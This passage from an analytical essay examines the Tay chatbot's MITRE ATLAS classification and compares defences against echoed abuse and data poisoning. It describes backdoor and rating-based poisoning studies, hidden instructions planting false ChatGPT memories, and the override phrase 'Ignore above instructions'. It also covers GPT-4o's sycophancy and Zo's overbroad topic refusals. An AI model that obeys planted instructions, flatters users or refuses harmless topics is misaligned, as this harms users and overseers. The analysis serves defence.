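If MITRE recorded only the messages Tay repeated, it would have to drop "Poisoning" from the title. It could keep the first step, but it would replace the second and third, on the supply chain and the training data, with a single step in which users exploited a badly designed feature. That step would fall under Exploit Public-Facing Application, which is still in the catalogue as AML.T0049.

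Another candidate is direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000), in which a user types instructions that override the developers' instructions to a language model. MITRE uses this label for an attack on MathGPT (AML.CS0016), an application that turned maths questions into computer code. The attacker typed commands beginning "Ignore above instructions" and got the application to run code of their choosing. MITRE doesn't class any part of that attack as poisoning. Tay's users also controlled its output by typing a sentence, but the repeat command was probably working as written, so they didn't have to override anything and AML.T0049 is the better fit.

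MITRE could label the harm Reputational Harm and User Harm. It might also keep its current label, Erode AI Model Integrity, which it applies rather loosely elsewhere. PoisonGPT (AML.CS0019), for example, was a language model that researchers altered to give a false answer about the first man on the moon. In that case, MITRE uses Erode AI Model Integrity for users' loss of trust in an application and Reputational Harm for their loss of trust in its makers. Tay damaged both kinds of trust, but if it only repeated what users said, the model itself was unchanged.

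The description could then state that users found a command that made Tay post any text they supplied, shared instructions for it on 4chan, and used it to publish abuse from Microsoft's account. It could add that Tay also wrote some offensive replies that nobody dictated, and that their origin is unknown.

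## What does the case teach about systems that learn from their users?

Few defences stop a chatbot both from echoing abuse and from being poisoned by it, but a filter on Tay's posts could have stopped much of the abuse whether or not the bot was learning. Experiments on newer language models show that users can poison a system just by using it, and that a large supply of honest data protects it less than one might expect.

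### Lessons drawn in 2016

Peter Lee wrote in his apology that the challenges with systems like Tay were as much social as technical. He argued that Microsoft could not predict every misuse, so it had to improve these systems by testing them with many people, often in public.

Critics faulted Microsoft's handling of the social risks because Twitter's harassment problem was already notorious. Motherboard, a technology site, wrote that the company seemed to have missed this problem completely. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) quotes several other critics. Caroline Sinders called a bot that people can teach to be racist "a design flaw", and the journalist Ethan Chiel objected to putting an easily abused bot on a service with so much abuse. Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote that designers have failed if they never ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

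Other critics suggested word filters, human moderators for the first few days, or a narrower range of replies. Lee's case for public trials doesn't rule out any of these measures, though moderators could have kept up with Tay only if Microsoft had let in far fewer people at first. Microsoft could have invited a few thousand strangers, filtered the bot's posts and still learned a lot about how people would misuse it.

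### How much did the setting matter?

Lee cited Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce as a more successful precedent. By 2016 it had held more than 10 billion conversations, according to Neff and Nagy, and Motherboard reported that it had never faced the kind of abuse that Tay did. Many of its users wanted company. An article from Santa Clara University quotes a newspaper report that people turned to XiaoIce after losing a job or a partner, and often told it "I love you".

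Neff and Nagy conclude that the setting explains much of the difference between the two bots, whose code they describe as functionally similar. They note that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter. Their explanation is plausible, because someone confiding in a bot privately has no audience to impress, while a Twitter user could share a shocking screenshot within minutes.

Still, XiaoIce and Tay also differed in language, in their users and in how long Microsoft had been improving them. Chinese networks censor political posts, and it is unclear whether XiaoIce had a repeat command. Tay's own conversations on Kik and GroupMe would make a better comparison, since the same bot talked to Americans there, mostly out of public view. The scandal was almost entirely about Twitter, which fits the idea that an audience mattered, but outsiders would rarely have seen abuse on the other two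 services.

Neff and Nagy mainly studied how people saw Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets about the bot, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their separate impressions. In one group of tweets, users treated Tay as a victim, an innocent program that had picked up the worst of humanity from Twitter. In another, they treated it as a threat, often referring to killer machines from films.

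Neff and Nagy don't give the size of either group, and they say they were not trying to explain why Tay became abusive. They argue that users and technology produced its behaviour together, which they call "symbiotic agency", so neither deserves all the blame. That is reasonable, but the sample tweets are more useful for deciding what a designer should change. Most of the people who wrote them took Tay's posts as a sign of what the bot had become, and few readers could have known which posts a user had dictated. A post Tay had only repeated could therefore damage Microsoft's reputation as much as something it had learned.

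### Zo

Microsoft launched Zo, Tay's successor, on Kik instead of Twitter and tried to keep it away from sensitive subjects, with mixed results. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent. A year later, Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin called Zo "politically correct to the worst possible extreme" in Quartz. She reported that it refused to continue when a user mentioned the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even in a neutral or friendly way, although it would discuss Christianity.

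Blocking topics is a crude way to prevent abuse. It shuts out people with something harmless to say, in this case mainly Muslims and Jews, and it doesn't stop every offensive remark. Even so, Zo ran for more than two years before Microsoft retired it in 2019, and it embarrassed the company much less than Tay had. The quieter launch on Kik may have helped as much as the blocked topics did.

### Which defence stops what?

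The two invented chatbots, Parrot and Magpie, show what each defence can do. Without any defence, both post the 250 abusive sentences that users dictate. Magpie also adds those sentences to its 1,000 harmless replies, so it then gives a stranger abuse 20 per cent of the time.

An output filter checks each reply before the bot posts it. If the filter catches nine in ten abusive sentences, each bot posts only 25 of the 250. The filter also cuts a stranger's chance of receiving abuse from Magpie to 2 per cent. But the abusive text remains in Magpie's stock, and Magpie will post it if someone weakens the filter or finds wording that the filter misses.

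Screening the training data means checking text before the bot learns from it. If this screening has the same success rate, 25 abusive sentences enter Magpie's stock, and a stranger's chance of getting one is 25 in 1,025, or about 2.4 per cent. Both bots still post all 250 sentences when users dictate them.

A cap limits how much any one user can contribute to the training data. If ten users dictated the 250 sentences and Magpie kept at most two from each, only 20 would get in, and the stranger's chance would again be about 2 per cent. The cap would make no difference if 250 people dictated one sentence each, so it works better against a few persistent pranksters than against a crowd from 4chan.

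Magpie's makers could also delay updates. They would add new sentences to a private copy of the bot and test the copy before releasing it. Even a one-day delay would have been longer than Tay's time online.

If bad data still gets through, the makers can roll Magpie back to its original 1,000 replies. Rollback can't undo what people have already read, and it doesn't help Parrot, whose stored replies never changed. The simplest defence against dictation is to remove the repeat command.

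| Defence | Against echo | Against poisoning | Closest ATLAS mitigation | Listed for AML.T0020? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Yes | Hides the result | Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) | No |
| Screening of training data | No | Yes | Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) | Yes |
| Cap on each user's influence | No | Yes, if the attackers are few | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004) | No |
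| Delayed updates with tests | No | Yes, if the tests look for the right fault | Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) | Yes |
| Rollback | No | Repairs it afterwards | AI Red Team (AML.M0035), which includes checking that rollback works | Yes |

MITRE now lists seven mitigations for training data poisoning. Sanitize Training Data suits Tay best because MITRE advises repeated screening for systems that keep learning, with a policy for removing offensive language. In AI Red Team, which MITRE added in July 2026, testers deliberately put poisoned records into the data to see whether the defences catch them. AI Bill of Materials (AML.M0023) and Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) are forms of record-keeping, which a company needs to find and remove bad data later.

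The remaining two mitigations would not have helped. Limit Model Artifact Release (AML.M0001) and Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) restrict outsiders' access to a company's models and datasets, but Tay's users only needed to send messages. The cap has no exact equivalent in the catalogue. AML.M0004 limits how many requests a user can make, and Tay may already have had such a limit, judging by its "please take a rest" message.

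MITRE lists output filters as a mitigation for prompt injection, but not for any of the four techniques in the Tay record. An engineer who followed the links from that record to its mitigations would miss the measure most likely to have stopped the dictated posts. Whether the case is classified as users poisoning Tay or only making it repeat their words therefore affects which defences an engineer finds.

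### When ratings become training data

Companies now often collect users' ratings of a chatbot's answers and periodically retrain the model on them. This feedback loop is slower than the one MITRE describes for Tay, so the company has time to test each update, but an episode in April 2025 showed that tests can still miss problems.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger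 and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had admitted in a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

No one had attacked the system. OpenAI had tested the update, and its standard tests looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on users' approval, which had probably helped to cause it.

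Rollback worked better. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single user could exploit ratings. Their simulated attacker could not write training examples directly, but could prompt the model so that it sometimes stated a falsehood, and then rate that answer highly. The researchers retrained a small language model on 200 such examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed,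 so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

The attack was much weaker when the questions were open-ended. The same 200 examples had no effect on what the model wrote about the animal, and in a preliminary test even 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was an exception and appeared in 60 per cent of open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, ratings might bring out offensive language fairly easily, since training data usually contains plenty of it, but the study did not test this.

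They also tried a second training method and called its results comparable, although the figures were only 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent for open-ended ones. They retrained only small, openly available models, and commercial companies may screen their ratings. A cap on ratings per account would also make the attack harder. With a limit of five, the attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings.

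### Is a large amount of honest data enough?

In the breakfast example, starting the bot with a million messages reduced the pickled-onion campaign's share to about one reply in 500. That bot copied the proportions in its data exactly, which language models don't always do. In Hillel and colleagues' test with false financial news, the model preferred the false answer 34 per cent of the time before poisoning and 73 per cent of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones.

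Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, trained 72 models from scratch. The largest had about 20 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest and was trained on about 20 times as much text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. In a related experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

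Backdoor results don't show that 250 tweets could have corrupted Tay. A backdoor affects only prompts that contain its trigger, and ordinary text probably contains little that contradicts it. According to MITRE, Tay abused people who had done nothing special, so the poisoned tweets had to compete with everything else the bot had learned about ordinary conversation.

Clean data can even make an attack stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text shows no sign of that trait. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000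 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provided a contrast, because they showed the same number task without the name or the German influence. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appeared together, so nothing in those lists linked German to the name in particular. The effect also appeared in a simple image classifier, without any copying between models. Adding correctly labelled digits raised its error rate on digits with a white patch from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

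This is a problem for anyone who screens data in separate batches. A word filter would not flag a list of numbers, and a model trained on the suspicious batch alone would seem normal. The company would have to test a model trained on the full mixture and include the trigger in its tests. Tay's users probably did nothing this elaborate, and simple screening for offensive words would have caught most of what they wrote.

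### Changes in memory

A chatbot's behaviour can also change without new training, because many assistants save notes about a user or reread earlier messages before they reply. MITRE classifies attacks on this material as a separate technique, *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080), in which an attacker gets instructions or preferences into the assistant's memory or into a conversation.

In one of MITRE's case studies (AML.CS0066), researchers hid instructions in an email or document that ChatGPT could read. These made ChatGPT save false memories containing orders to keep sensitive information and obey the attacker in later conversations. Even without an attacker, OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made ChatGPT's flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

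Poisoned memory is usually easier to contain and repair than poisoned weights. A bad entry in the memory stored for one user affects only that user, unless several users share the memory, and the company can delete it. Everyone who uses the model shares its weights, and the company can't simply delete the effect of one bad example from them, so it usually has to restore an earlier version or retrain. For memory, MITRE recommends Memory Hardening (AML.M0031), which includes keeping users' records separate, noting where each entry came from, and keeping old versions to restore.

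Tay's profiles of its users were a simple memory of this kind, and the bot may also have had a memory shared across users. Neff and Nagy write that XiaoIce and Tay could store conversations, search them and rank possible replies, but their source was an account of XiaoIce by the head of its development team. If Tay added new conversations to a shared store during the day, it could have repeated one user's abuse to others without any change to its weights, and Microsoft could have removed the abuse by deleting those entries.
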